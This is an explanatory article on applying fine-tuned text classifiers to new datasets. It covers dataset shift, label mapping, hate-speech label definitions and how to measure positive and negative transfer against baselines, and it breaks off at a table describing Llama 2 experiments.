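# Applying a fine-tuned text classifier to a different dataset: positive and negative transfer

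## What it means to reuse a fine-tuned text classifier on new data

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. People often build one by taking a language model that already handles general text and training it further on a few thousand labelled examples. The classifier is then often used on texts unlike those examples. For instance, a shop might download a published classifier trained on film reviews and use it to sort comments about kettles and phone chargers.

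Results vary a good deal, even between two sets of product reviews. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 film reviews from the IMDB website and then ran it on other datasets with no further training. It labelled 91.45% of unseen IMDB reviews correctly. On product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart it reached 85.55%, 22 points above the 63.55% for the same model without the film-review training. On Amazon product reviews it reached 31.40%, about the same as the 31.80% for the original model. The labels may explain part of the difference. IMDB has two, Flipkart has three, and the Amazon set has five star ratings that are equally common, so a model that only ever gives two answers cannot get more than 40% of the Amazon set right.

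### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict missing or following words in a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. The base model is the language model before this fine-tuning, though it may already have had other training, such as in following instructions. A fine-tuned checkpoint is the set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved after fine-tuning. The source dataset is the one used to fine-tune the checkpoint, and the target dataset is the different one it then has to label.

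Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small addition. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it has nine million entries. At a "rank" of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have 48,000 entries. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. The trained A and B matrices make up a LoRA adapter, a file small enough to share and swap easily. The film-review classifier above was an adapter of rank 64.

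Public checkpoints and adapters usually come with a short description called a model card. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, for example, is a compact model fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews. Its card lists the model's accuracy as 91.3% on SST-2's development set and gives no figure for any other kind of text. The card also includes a warning about bias. For a sentence stating only where a film was shot, the probability of "positive" was 0.89 when the country was France and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan. Hugging Face advises users to probe for such biases on their own use cases.

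Prompting involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. Brown and colleagues set out the usual terms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020): zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction, and few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples. For classification, the instruction comes with the text and a description of each candidate label, as in the benchmark *BTZSC* (2026).

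Prompting now rivals fine-tuning on some classification tasks. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but fine-tuned classifiers outperformed most of them on genre and topic, where the categories follow specific written guidelines. Krishna and colleagues also gave three worked examples to Llama 3.2 1B, and it scored 90.95% on Flipkart, higher than the film-review adapter above, which used a model nearly three times as large. A claim that fine-tuning helped or hurt therefore needs a stated baseline, usually the base model's score on the target dataset. Transfer is positive when the fine-tuned model scores above the baseline and negative when it scores below.

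The scores themselves come in two main kinds. Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. F1 works one label at a time and combines precision (of the texts given this label, how many deserve it) with recall (of the texts that deserve it, how many got it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the per-label F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 is calculated from the decisions for all labels pooled together, and it equals accuracy when each text gets exactly one label.

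The choice of metric matters most when one label dominates. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so always answering "positive" would give an accuracy of about 81% and a macro-F1 of about 0.30. The film-review adapter's accuracy of 85.55% is only four to five points above that baseline, and the base model's 63.55% is well below it. Rankings can also change with the metric. On one Vietnamese dataset in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026), the model with the highest accuracy was GLiNER (62.30%), but the one with the highest macro-F1 was JEV (37.31%).

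### Two ways to get a label out of a language model

Language models predict words, so using one as a classifier requires a way to turn its output into a category. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares the two usual methods on patents.

One method adds a new layer, the classification head. The language model processes the text and produces a list of numbers, s, at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The head computes z = Ws + b, which gives one score per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. W and b initially contain no information about the categories. Fine-tuning trains them, normally together with a LoRA adapter.

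The other method keeps the model's ordinary word prediction. A prompt presents the text and ends with something like "Answer:", and the classifier compares the probabilities of the permitted label words as the next token. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over the rest of its vocabulary. Dividing by the total for the permitted words gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is "yes". *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) has this rule in general form:

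When the permitted labels are restricted to a set C, the probability of a label c in C is P(c | prompt; C) = P(c | prompt) / Σ P(c′ | prompt), where the sum is over every label c′ in C.

The permitted set is the classifier's output space.

Small mistakes are easy to make when comparing label words. One source of error is *tokenisation*, the splitting of text into tokens. For the models in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), "yes" is one token with a space in front and two without, and using the wrong form would corrupt the score without any error message. Longer labels can also cause errors. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the probability of "very positive" is the product of the probabilities of its two tokens, so it tends to be lower than that of a one-word label even where "very positive" is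 the better description. Yousefiramandi and Cooney paired each category with a capital letter and restricted the model's output to the permitted answers.

Neither method was clearly better in the tests. On patents with one label each, the best model with a classification head had a micro-F1 of 0.860 and the best model answering in words had 0.853, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The method with a head required training far fewer weights, 12.2 million compared with 167.8 million.

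A classification head has a fixed number of numbered outputs, and on a new dataset output 1 still means whatever it meant in the source dataset. A model that answers in words can at least accept a new list of labels in its prompt. *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching for Few-Shot Graph Learning* (2026) makes this argument for a language model trained to sort research papers into the categories of one collection and then tested on three others, where it beat earlier methods of its kind. But a model that accepts new labels may not use them well. The IMDB adapter also answered in words, and it gained nothing on Amazon's star ratings.

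### Direct transfer and intermediate-task training

Direct transfer means running a fine-tuned checkpoint on the target dataset with no further training, and it is the subject from here on. *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching* calls it "cross-dataset zero-shot transfer", which is easy to confuse with zero-shot prompting. In direct transfer, however, the model has already been fine-tuned on other data.

Much of the older literature on transfer between language tasks concerns a different procedure, intermediate-task training, in which the researcher fine-tunes a model on one task, fine-tunes it again on the target task's own labelled examples, and only then measures the score. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, did this for 110 pairs of tasks with RoBERTa, a leading model of the time. Training first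 on film-review sentiment lowered the final score by 0.4 points on average across ten target tasks, with changes ranging from −6.4 to +2.6. Training first on Cosmos QA, a set of questions about everyday situations, raised the score by 2.6 points on average. The related work covered in *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) is also largely about choosing a good first task.

These numbers do not carry over to direct transfer. The second round of fine-tuning can correct many of a checkpoint's errors, so a checkpoint that labels the target badly may still be a good place to start training. Intermediate-task studies also use the score of the base model fine-tuned on the target alone as their baseline, whereas in direct transfer that score is the in-distribution ceiling, the level expected with target training data.

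Both literatures nevertheless use the term "negative transfer". In *The (In)Effectiveness of Intermediate Task Training For Domain Adaptation*, Mohapatra and Mohapatra (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, on IMDB film reviews and then on text messages labelled as spam or not. It reached an accuracy of 0.62, against 0.71 for BERT trained on the messages alone, which they call negative transfer. The result shows that the film reviews were poor preparation for learning to detect spam, but not how an IMDB checkpoint would perform on another dataset without further training.

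### Three ways for two datasets to differ

People often use "dataset", "domain" and "task" interchangeably. In *Transferability in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) define a task as a labelling function, the rule that gives each input its correct output, and a domain as a probability distribution over inputs, roughly the kinds of text that appear and how often. A dataset is a finite sample of texts from some domain, with labels that follow some rule. Sorting book reviews and kettle reviews into positive and negative is one task in two domains. Labelling the same online comments for sentiment and then for toxicity is two tasks in one domain.

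Two datasets of texts x and labels y can differ in which texts occur, how often each label occurs, or the rule that connects texts to labels.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the texts, P(x) | the right label for a given text, P(y given x) | film reviews, then kettle reviews, with the same idea of "positive" |
| Prior shift | the label frequencies, P(y) | what texts with a given label look like, P(x given y) | half the reviews are positive, then four in five |
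| Concept shift | the labelling rule, P(y given x) | possibly everything else, down to the texts themselves | a three-star review counts as positive, then as negative |

Prior shift, a change in the proportions of the classes, can change the best prediction for a text even when people write the same way and mean the same things. Suppose the phrase "it's fine" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with that phrase is positive with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third, so the best guess is "negative". If 80% are positive, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds, so the best guess is "positive". A classifier fitted to the balanced data will still predict "negative".

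Real pairs of datasets usually combine several kinds of shift. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) used millions of Amazon reviews of books and electronics, which differ in both vocabulary and ratings. Five-star reviews made up 58.2% of the book reviews and 45.7% of the electronics reviews, while one-star reviews made up 9.3% and 19.3%. Changing the star rating at which a review counts as positive is enough to produce concept shift. They consider concept shift the hardest case because nothing in the classifier's training data reflects the change, and they think handling it requires further learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

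Terminology varies between papers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "label shift" for a change in label frequencies, which the table calls prior shift, while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses it for concept shift.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of scores from fine-tuning one model on each of several datasets and testing every model on every dataset. The example below uses invented accuracies for three datasets that all use the labels "positive" and "negative".

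| Fine-tuned on ↓ / tested on → | Film reviews | Product reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 80 | 78 | 66 |
| Film reviews | **93** | 86 | 61 |
| Product reviews | 88 | **94** | 68 |
| Tweets | 79 | 80 | **82** |

The cells in bold form the diagonal, where source and target are the same dataset and the model is tested on new texts of the kind it was trained on. Each is also the ceiling for its column. Every other cell below the top row is a case of direct transfer. The film-review model scores 86 on products, above the base model's 78, so transfer is positive. On tweets it scores 61, below the base model's 66, so transfer is negative.

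Comparisons are safest down a column, where every score comes from the same test set. Along the film-review row, accuracy falls from 93 on film reviews to 61 on tweets, but part of that drop occurs because tweets are harder to classify. Even the model trained on tweets reaches only 82 on them. The table need not be symmetric, since the model trained on film reviews scores 86 on product reviews, while the model trained on product reviews scores 88 on film reviews.

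Krishna and colleagues published a matrix with this layout that includes mathematics and programming tasks, and a single row can show both positive and negative transfer. Their adapter trained on Amazon reviews scored 69.05% on IMDB, compared with 51.45% for the base model, but 39.95% on Flipkart, compared with 63.55% for the base model. Pruksachatkun and colleagues instead put the sources in columns and the targets in rows. Their cells contain changes from the baseline, so a 0.7 is a small gain rather than a score.

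## When two datasets share an output space

A transfer matrix assumes that all its datasets have the same output space. Datasets can share an output space in a weak or a strong sense, and a checkpoint will usually run without an error either way.

The weakest match is having the same number of labels. A classification head with two outputs can process any two-label dataset, so a film-review classifier could be run on emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", but its accuracy would be meaningless. A closer match also has the same label names assigned to the same output numbers, so that output 1 is "positive" in both datasets. In the closest match, the labels also have the same meaning, so people following either dataset's rules would give the same text the same label. Concept shift occurs when the label names match but their meanings differ.

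Someone who downloads a classifier may know only how many labels it has. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) report more than 106,000 text-classification models on Hugging Face's hub, and they examined a new one that had no documentation and output only 0 or 1. They generated sentences with a language model and looked at which label the classifier gave each one. Sentences labelled 0 tended to be critical and those labelled 1 approving, so they concluded that the model classified sentiment. They also compared the sentences with those for five classifiers whose tasks they knew. Label 0 was closest to "very negative" in a sentiment classifier, with a similarity of 0.36, but the "legitimate" label of a spam filter was second at 0.31. This kind of probing can suggest what a label means, but it can't easily show how the original annotators labelled borderline cases such as lukewarm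 reviews.

### Label order

Hugging Face warns in its guide *Process text data* that models do not always use their dataset's label numbering, especially for natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, numbers the labels entailment 0, neutral 1 and contradiction 2, but several public checkpoints fine-tuned on it use 0 for contradiction and 2 for entailment. Either order works as long as whoever scores the model knows which one it uses.

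In *Got random accuracy*, a user called chord reported that a RoBERTa checkpoint from the hub did no better than guessing on MNLI's own validation data. Subtracting each label from 2, which reverses the numbering, raised the accuracy to about 80%. In *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*, a discussion on another checkpoint's page, a user asked whether the reversed label list needed correcting and was told that it didn't, because the model had been trained with that order.

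If two datasets number entailment and contradiction in opposite ways, an accurate classifier can appear to be guessing. Suppose it is right on 90% of the pairs in each class and splits its errors evenly between the other two labels. Neutral has the same number in both datasets, so 90% of neutral pairs still score as correct. An entailment pair scores as correct only if the classifier mistakes it for a contradiction, which happens 5% of the time, and the same holds in reverse for contradiction pairs. If the classes are equally common, accuracy is (90 + 5 + 5) / 3, or 33.3%, the same as chance. If none of the three numbers match, accuracy is 5%. With two labels, swapping them reduces accuracy from 90% to 10%.

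In *MNLI Inference on a fine-tuned model from hub*, Ali93H got about 7% accuracy from four well-known checkpoints, including one from Microsoft. The same evaluation script worked on checkpoints for two other tasks. Random guessing would score about 33%, so 7% suggests that the classifiers were good and the label numbering was wrong. The thread ends with a link to a script change that adds an "MNLI compatible mode".

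The same mistake can look like negative transfer. In the forum thread *Small Doubt*, a user asked about odd results from running a DeBERTa checkpoint fine-tuned on MNLI on SNLI, another NLI dataset. The reply attributed them to a difference in label numbering between the model and SNLI. It said contradiction and neutral were swapped, but the two lists it gave show a swap of contradiction and entailment.

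Hugging Face provides a function that renumbers a dataset's labels to match a model's, but it relies on label names, and some uploaders leave the default placeholders. In *Align label mapping with rte config of glue dataset*, Hugging Face staff member lewtun asked one uploader to replace the defaults so that the company's automatic evaluator could score the model. The checking tool in *StepGap* (2026) instead tests the classifier directly by entering "A cat is an animal." as both premise and hypothesis and taking the highest-scoring output as entailment. One such test is enough to choose between two known orders, but three labels have six possible orders, and identifying entailment still leaves two.

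### Converting one set of labels into another

Researchers often make two datasets match by converting the labels of one. Every such conversion discards information, and different conversion choices can produce datasets with the same label names but different contents.

Star ratings are the most familiar case. A dataset might have 1,000 product reviews, with 200 at each rating from one to five. To convert the ratings to "positive" and "negative", someone must decide how to treat the three-star reviews. Counting them as negative gives 400 positive and 600 negative reviews, and counting them as positive reverses those figures. Dropping them leaves 400 of each and removes many of the hardest texts, so scores will probably rise. A classifier that perfectly follows the rule "three stars is negative" gets only 800 of the 1,000 right if the target dataset counts three stars as positive. The conversion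 also erases the difference between one-star and two-star reviews.

The STS Benchmark contains sentence pairs that people rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning), with no obvious cut-off for what counts as a paraphrase. To test a yes-or-no paraphrase classifier on it, a researcher has to choose a threshold t and label pairs that score at least t as paraphrases. With t = 3, a pair rated 3.0 gets the same label as one rated 5.0 but a different label from one rated 2.9. Raising t to 4 relabels every pair rated from 3 up to, but not including, 4 as a non-paraphrase, which makes the definition of a paraphrase stricter and lowers the share of positives. Hate-speech researchers face the same choice with Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), whose continuous severity scores need a cut-off before ordinary classifiers can use them, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *PersonaHate*.

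Collapsing NLI to two classes usually means merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". The merged label no longer separates statements that the premise rules out from those it leaves open. If the three original classes were equally common, always answering "not entailment" gives 67% accuracy, up from 33% for any constant answer before the merge.

A three-way classifier also needs a rule for converting its probabilities into a label. Suppose it gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. Choosing the top label and then merging neutral with contradiction gives "entailment". Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first gives "not entailment", at 0.60. The tool in *StepGap*, which accepts entailment or contradiction only if its probability is at least 0.5, would return "neutral".

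### What counts as hate

Most hate-speech datasets can be reduced to "hate" and "not hate", which makes the label names easy to match, but their meanings are much harder to match. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, define hate speech as abusive language that targets specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane language that need not be abusive or hateful. So a friendly message full of swearing is toxic but not hateful, while an insult to an ethnic group without swear words can be hateful but not toxic. They add that very few computer science papers on the subject say which definition they use. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), some dataset creators adopt an earlier definition of hate speech, others write their own, and some define only the individual labels.

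*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) shows the gap between toxicity and hate. The researchers trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and ran it on tweets, where it caught 94% of those that annotators had marked as abusive. Among tweets on explicitly offensive topics, it caught all the abusive ones and 99% of the hateful ones, but it labelled only 26% of the normal ones correctly. Normal tweets on these topics were rare, 0.1% of the normal class, but the errors suggest that the classifier had largely learned to detect coarse language. The researchers concluded that the Wikipedia data were poorly suited to finding sexist or racist tweets.

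Many hate-speech datasets have a middle label, "offensive", and researchers who need two classes handle it differently. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) counts offensive posts as not hate. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) counts them as hate, with a warning that this simplification may inflate recall on some datasets. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, leave most of them out. If most annotators marked a post in HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, as offensive, it would be a negative example under the first paper's rule, a positive example under the second's, and absent from the third's data.

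Shubeli and colleagues measured transfer between three English datasets after converting all the labels to "hate" and "not hate". Davidson and HatEval consist of tweets, and HatEval covers hate against women and immigrants. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, using between 2,000 and 7,334 examples, and ran each fine-tuned model on the other two datasets. They also gave the texts to Llama 3 8B, a newer model, with a prompt and two worked examples but no further training.

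Their metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on ranking, so a change in the share of hateful texts does not by itself lower it.

| Fine-tuned on ↓ / tested on → | Davidson | HatEval | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | – | 0.704 | 0.690 |
| HatEval | 0.703 | – | 0.669 |
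| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.655 | – |
| Nothing (Llama 3, prompted) | 0.945 | 0.799 | 0.877 |

On other hate datasets, the BERT checkpoints trained specifically to detect hate averaged 0.672, while Llama 3, a general model, averaged 0.874 with a good prompt. When Shubeli and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints further on 2,000 human-labelled texts from each target dataset, the BERT average rose to 0.891.

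These scores mix differences in the texts with differences in the labelling rule. Llama 3's errors show the differences between the rules more clearly, because it judged all three datasets with the same ten prompts. Among the texts where it gave one answer a probability of at least 0.85, its label differed from the human label for 7.3% in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain. In 99% of the HateXplain disagreements, Llama 3 labelled the post hateful and the human label was "not hate". The conversion probably explains part of this, because the "not hate" class for HateXplain included posts on which the annotators had reached no majority.

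Davidson may have been easy for the opposite reason. Its "not hate" class held only tweets that most annotators found neither hateful nor offensive, which left few borderline cases. Its "hate" class was broad, since 69.8% of it was tweets that most annotators had called offensive and at least one had called hate. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that the Davidson results therefore partly measure detection of offensive language.

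The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that Davidson's "hate speech" is very different from the label of the same name in the Waseem dataset, but relatively close to HatEval's. Consistent with this, the two highest AUCs among the fine-tuned BERT checkpoints are for transfer between Davidson and HatEval, though the next score is only slightly lower.

Labelling can also differ within one dataset. Shubeli and colleagues point out that tweets with certain hashtags or terms were labelled "hate" at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets. For their main experiments, they therefore made a new test set from part of the training data. A BERT model trained first on Davidson, then on Llama 3's labels and 2,000 human labels from HatEval, scored 0.871 on the new test set, while the same procedure gave 0.657 on the official one.

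Edman and colleagues, who combined 36 English datasets, could check label agreement more directly because some texts appeared in more than one dataset. After they reduced the labels to two classes, "hateful or offensive" and everything else, only 75 examples (0.01% of the total) still had conflicting labels. This is reassuring, but the check could not detect disagreement about whether a text was hateful or merely offensive.

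Ready-made hate-speech detectors are uneven as well. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them on four benchmarks and reported these F1 scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Davidson | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| MHS | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

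Of the four detectors, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, is the best on HateBenchSet, a collection of texts written by language models, and the worst on MHS. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, is the worst on HateBenchSet and the best on MHS, so a user could not have known which detector to choose from a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imbalanced training data may be responsible. Different definitions of hate could produce the same pattern, and so could the cut-off chosen for the MHS severity scores, because F1, unlike AUC, depends on that cut-off.

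### Recasting every task as entailment

A researcher can turn every task into NLI instead of converting labels for each pair of datasets. The text becomes the premise, and each candidate label becomes a hypothesis, such as "This sentence expresses joy". The classifier scores every hypothesis and picks the one with the highest probability of entailment. Its output space stays the same, so adding a label only requires writing a new hypothesis.

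*Towards Distribution-shift Robust Text Classification of Emotional Content* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2023) compared NLI models with ordinary fine-tuned classifiers on datasets whose label names matched. The paper reduced GoEmotions to the six labels of the Emotion dataset: love, joy, sadness, anger, fear and surprise. Two checkpoints fine-tuned on Emotion reached F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.47 on the reduced GoEmotions, and a BERT model fine-tuned on GoEmotions scored 0.27 on Emotion. Three NLI models with no training on emotions scored 0.63 to 0.74 on GoEmotions and 0.51 to 0.54 on Emotion. On XED, another emotion dataset, the best fine-tuned checkpoints scored slightly higher than the best NLI model, at 0.47 against 0.45.

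In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) trained on many tasks in this format at once. They merged five NLI datasets into about 885,000 pairs labelled "entailment" or "not entailment", then added 28 other datasets, including ones for sentiment, emotion, toxicity, topics and spam. For each label, they read the dataset's paper or annotator instructions and wrote a plain-language hypothesis. During training, each text appeared once with the correct hypothesis and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. They took at most 500 texts per label and 5,000 per dataset from these 28 datasets, 51,731 in all, so that no single dataset would dominate.

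The format always has two outputs in the same order, but the meaning of each label depends on how someone words the hypothesis. Laurer and colleagues put the type of text into some hypotheses, as in "This app review text expresses positive sentiment", to help the model tell similar tasks apart and so reduce the risk of negative transfer. The method is slower with many labels, because the model has to process the text once for each hypothesis.

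To measure performance on unseen tasks, Laurer and colleagues trained 28 more models, each on all the data except one of the 28 added datasets, and tested each on the dataset left out. They compared these models with a baseline trained only on the five NLI datasets. Their metric was balanced accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly in each class, averaged across classes so that a common label does not dominate the score. Training on the other tasks raised the score on the unseen dataset by 9.4% on average, but the baseline did better on a few datasets.

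Their example of this negative transfer is Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences about finance labelled positive, negative or neutral. Several other sentiment datasets in the training mix had only "positive" and "negative". The extra training lowered the smaller, base-sized DeBERTa model's score on Financial PhraseBank. Laurer and colleagues presume that the model predicted "neutral" too rarely because the remaining data contained too few examples of it. In two-way sentiment data, one of the hypotheses "positive" and "negative" is always correct, so this data doesn't train a model to reject both.

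The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by adding neutral examples or removing the two-way datasets. The large DeBERTa model had no such loss on the same dataset, and they do not say why. Two-way training data may therefore have caused the loss, but may not always cause one.

Edman and colleagues have since tried a similar idea with a model that answers in words. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on their 36 datasets and kept nearly all the original labels instead of reducing them to two. Each prompt names the category in question or lists the options. Across 17 tasks the model averaged 70.3, mostly in macro-F1, against 68.0 for models trained on one dataset at a time, and it beat them on 14 tasks. All the tasks come from datasets in its training mix, so the result shows that one model can learn many conflicting labelling schemes, but not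 how well it would handle a scheme it has never seen. On HatEval's official test of hate versus not hate, the model scored 56.8 despite having trained on HatEval examples, while OpenAI's GPT5-mini scored 66.8 from a prompt alone.

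## Positive and negative transfer: definitions and experiments

On HatEval, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored ten points below a prompted GPT5-mini. That gap alone doesn't show that fine-tuning hurt Qwen3, since Qwen3 might have scored lower still without the training. Whether transfer is positive or negative depends on a subtraction:

transfer = target score of the fine-tuned checkpoint − target score of the baseline

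The two scores need to use the same test texts, metric and method of reading a label from the model's output. Most disagreements about whether a checkpoint transfers well involve a difference in one of these or in the choice of baseline.

### Where the term comes from

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues with discovering the effect in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005). In that paper, written for a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference, they warned that transfer learning "may actually hinder performance if the tasks are too dissimilar". They wanted methods that could detect the harm with very little data from the target task. Detecting it is still a problem for someone who has a downloaded classifier and only thirty labelled comments.

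*Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) turned the warning into a formal condition. Let S be the source data, T the target data and A a training method. Negative transfer occurs when

error(A(S, T)) > error(A(∅, T))

Here error is measured on the target, and ∅ means the same method receives no source data. The survey calls the difference between the two sides the negative transfer gap.

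The comparison has to use the same method with and without the source data. If it instead compared the best possible method that has the source data with the best possible method that lacks it, negative transfer could never happen, because the best method could always ignore the source data. If it compared one particular method with the best possible method that uses only target data, a poor method that ignored the source data would count as negative transfer even though it had transferred nothing.

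In direct transfer there is no target training data, so "the same method without the source data" is just the base model. A language model that answers in words can be prompted to classify the target dataset without fine-tuning, and its score is a natural baseline. A model with a classification head has no such baseline, because an untrained head can only guess. Almost any trained classifier would beat guessing, so calling that "positive transfer" would mean very little. Studies of BERT and similar models therefore need another baseline.

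Measuring the sign also takes labelled target texts. The survey makes this point about the formal gap, which nobody can calculate without target labels.

### Four baselines

As an invented example, suppose a target dataset has two labels and 55% of its texts are labelled positive. A base model classifies 60% of the texts correctly with an instruction alone and 68% with a few worked examples. After fine-tuning on another dataset, it classifies 65% correctly with no examples in the prompt. A much stronger current model gets 80% right from a prompt.

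| Baseline | Accuracy | Transferred model's 65% minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | 55% | +10 |
| Base model, zero-shot | 60% | +5 |
| Base model, few-shot | 68% | −3 |
| Strong current model, prompted | 80% | −15 |

The same 65% counts as positive transfer against the first two baselines and negative transfer against the other two. All four baselines are valid, but they suit different questions.

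A classifier should at least beat the baseline of always predicting the most common label, which requires no model. Beating this baseline is weak evidence that fine-tuning helped, because the base model might beat it too.

The zero-shot base model is the closest match to the formal condition, since the only difference between the two scores is the training on the source dataset. This makes it the right baseline for measuring the effect of that training. However, a base model can do badly for trivial reasons, such as not understanding what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Fine-tuning on almost any dataset with the same labels would fix that, and the gain would look like knowledge carried over from the source.

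A few worked examples in the prompt can also improve the base model, which makes the few-shot base model a more demanding baseline. The comparison is slightly unequal because the examples usually come from the target dataset, and the transferred model has seen none. This hardly matters for a practical decision, since anyone who can label six texts can write a few-shot prompt. In published results, the sign of transfer does change with the baseline. On Flipkart reviews, Krishna and colleagues' film-review adapter beat its own base model but lost to a smaller model given three examples.

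A strong current model in the fourth row matters to someone choosing what to run, but it has no bearing on whether the source training helped or hurt. A transferred classifier that performs worse than such a model can still be the sensible choice, because the stronger model may cost more per text or the texts may be too private to send to an outside company.

### Harm inside a net gain

Even with a fixed baseline, a single accuracy figure can hide many new errors. In the example above, suppose the target test set has 1,000 texts, and the base model labels 600 correctly and the transferred model 650, a gain of five points. That gain could come from 120 texts changing from wrong to right and 70 from right to wrong.

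| | Transferred model right | Transferred model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 530 | 70 |
| Base model wrong | 120 | 280 |

The transferred model gets 70 of the 600 texts that the earlier model classified correctly wrong, nearly 12%. These errors matter little if they are scattered at random, but if most are complaints that the new model classifies as praise, a shop that uses the classifier to find unhappy customers is worse off than before, despite the higher accuracy. The totals of 600 and 650 correct answers would be the same if the new model had fixed 50 answers and broken none, so only a text-by-text comparison of the two models can distinguish these cases.

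The two counts also help in judging whether the sign of the net change is reliable. If fine-tuning made no real difference and each changed answer were equally likely to be fixed or broken, the net change would have a standard deviation of about √(120 + 70), or 14 texts. The net gain of 50 is more than three times that. With only 100 test texts and the same proportions, fine-tuning would fix 12 answers and break 7. The net gain of 5 would be only slightly more than the standard deviation of 4.4, so another sample of 100 texts could show a loss.

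Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, use "hidden negative transfer" for correct predictions that become wrong after transfer. They trained models on news text and then on tweets, and compared them with models trained only on the tweets. On a dataset of tweets where the model has to mark phrases, the news training corrected about 4.7% of the predictions and made about 1.7% wrong, for a net gain of about 3%. Corrections outnumbered new errors on all the English datasets they tested, so the net gains alone would have shown only a benefit.

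The new errors reflected patterns learned from news. In news, a capital letter inside a sentence nearly always marks a name, so the models pretrained on news mistook "Award", "Charity" and "Night" in tweets for proper nouns. They also tended to read the "'s" in phrases like "How's it going" as a possessive. The errors remained even though Meftah and colleagues then trained every model on the target data. Direct transfer omits that training, so there is no reason to expect fewer of these errors.

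### Llama 2 on sentiment, paraphrase and inference

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broader tests of direct transfer between datasets with matching labels. For each of three classification tasks, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model now several generations old, on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset and tested it on others.

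| Task | Source dataset | Target datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon product reviews | SST-2 (film reviews), Yelp reviews |
| Paraphrase detection | PAWS (Wikipedia sentences) | QQP (questions from Quora), STS-B |
| Natural language inference | MNLI | RTE, GPT-3 NLI |

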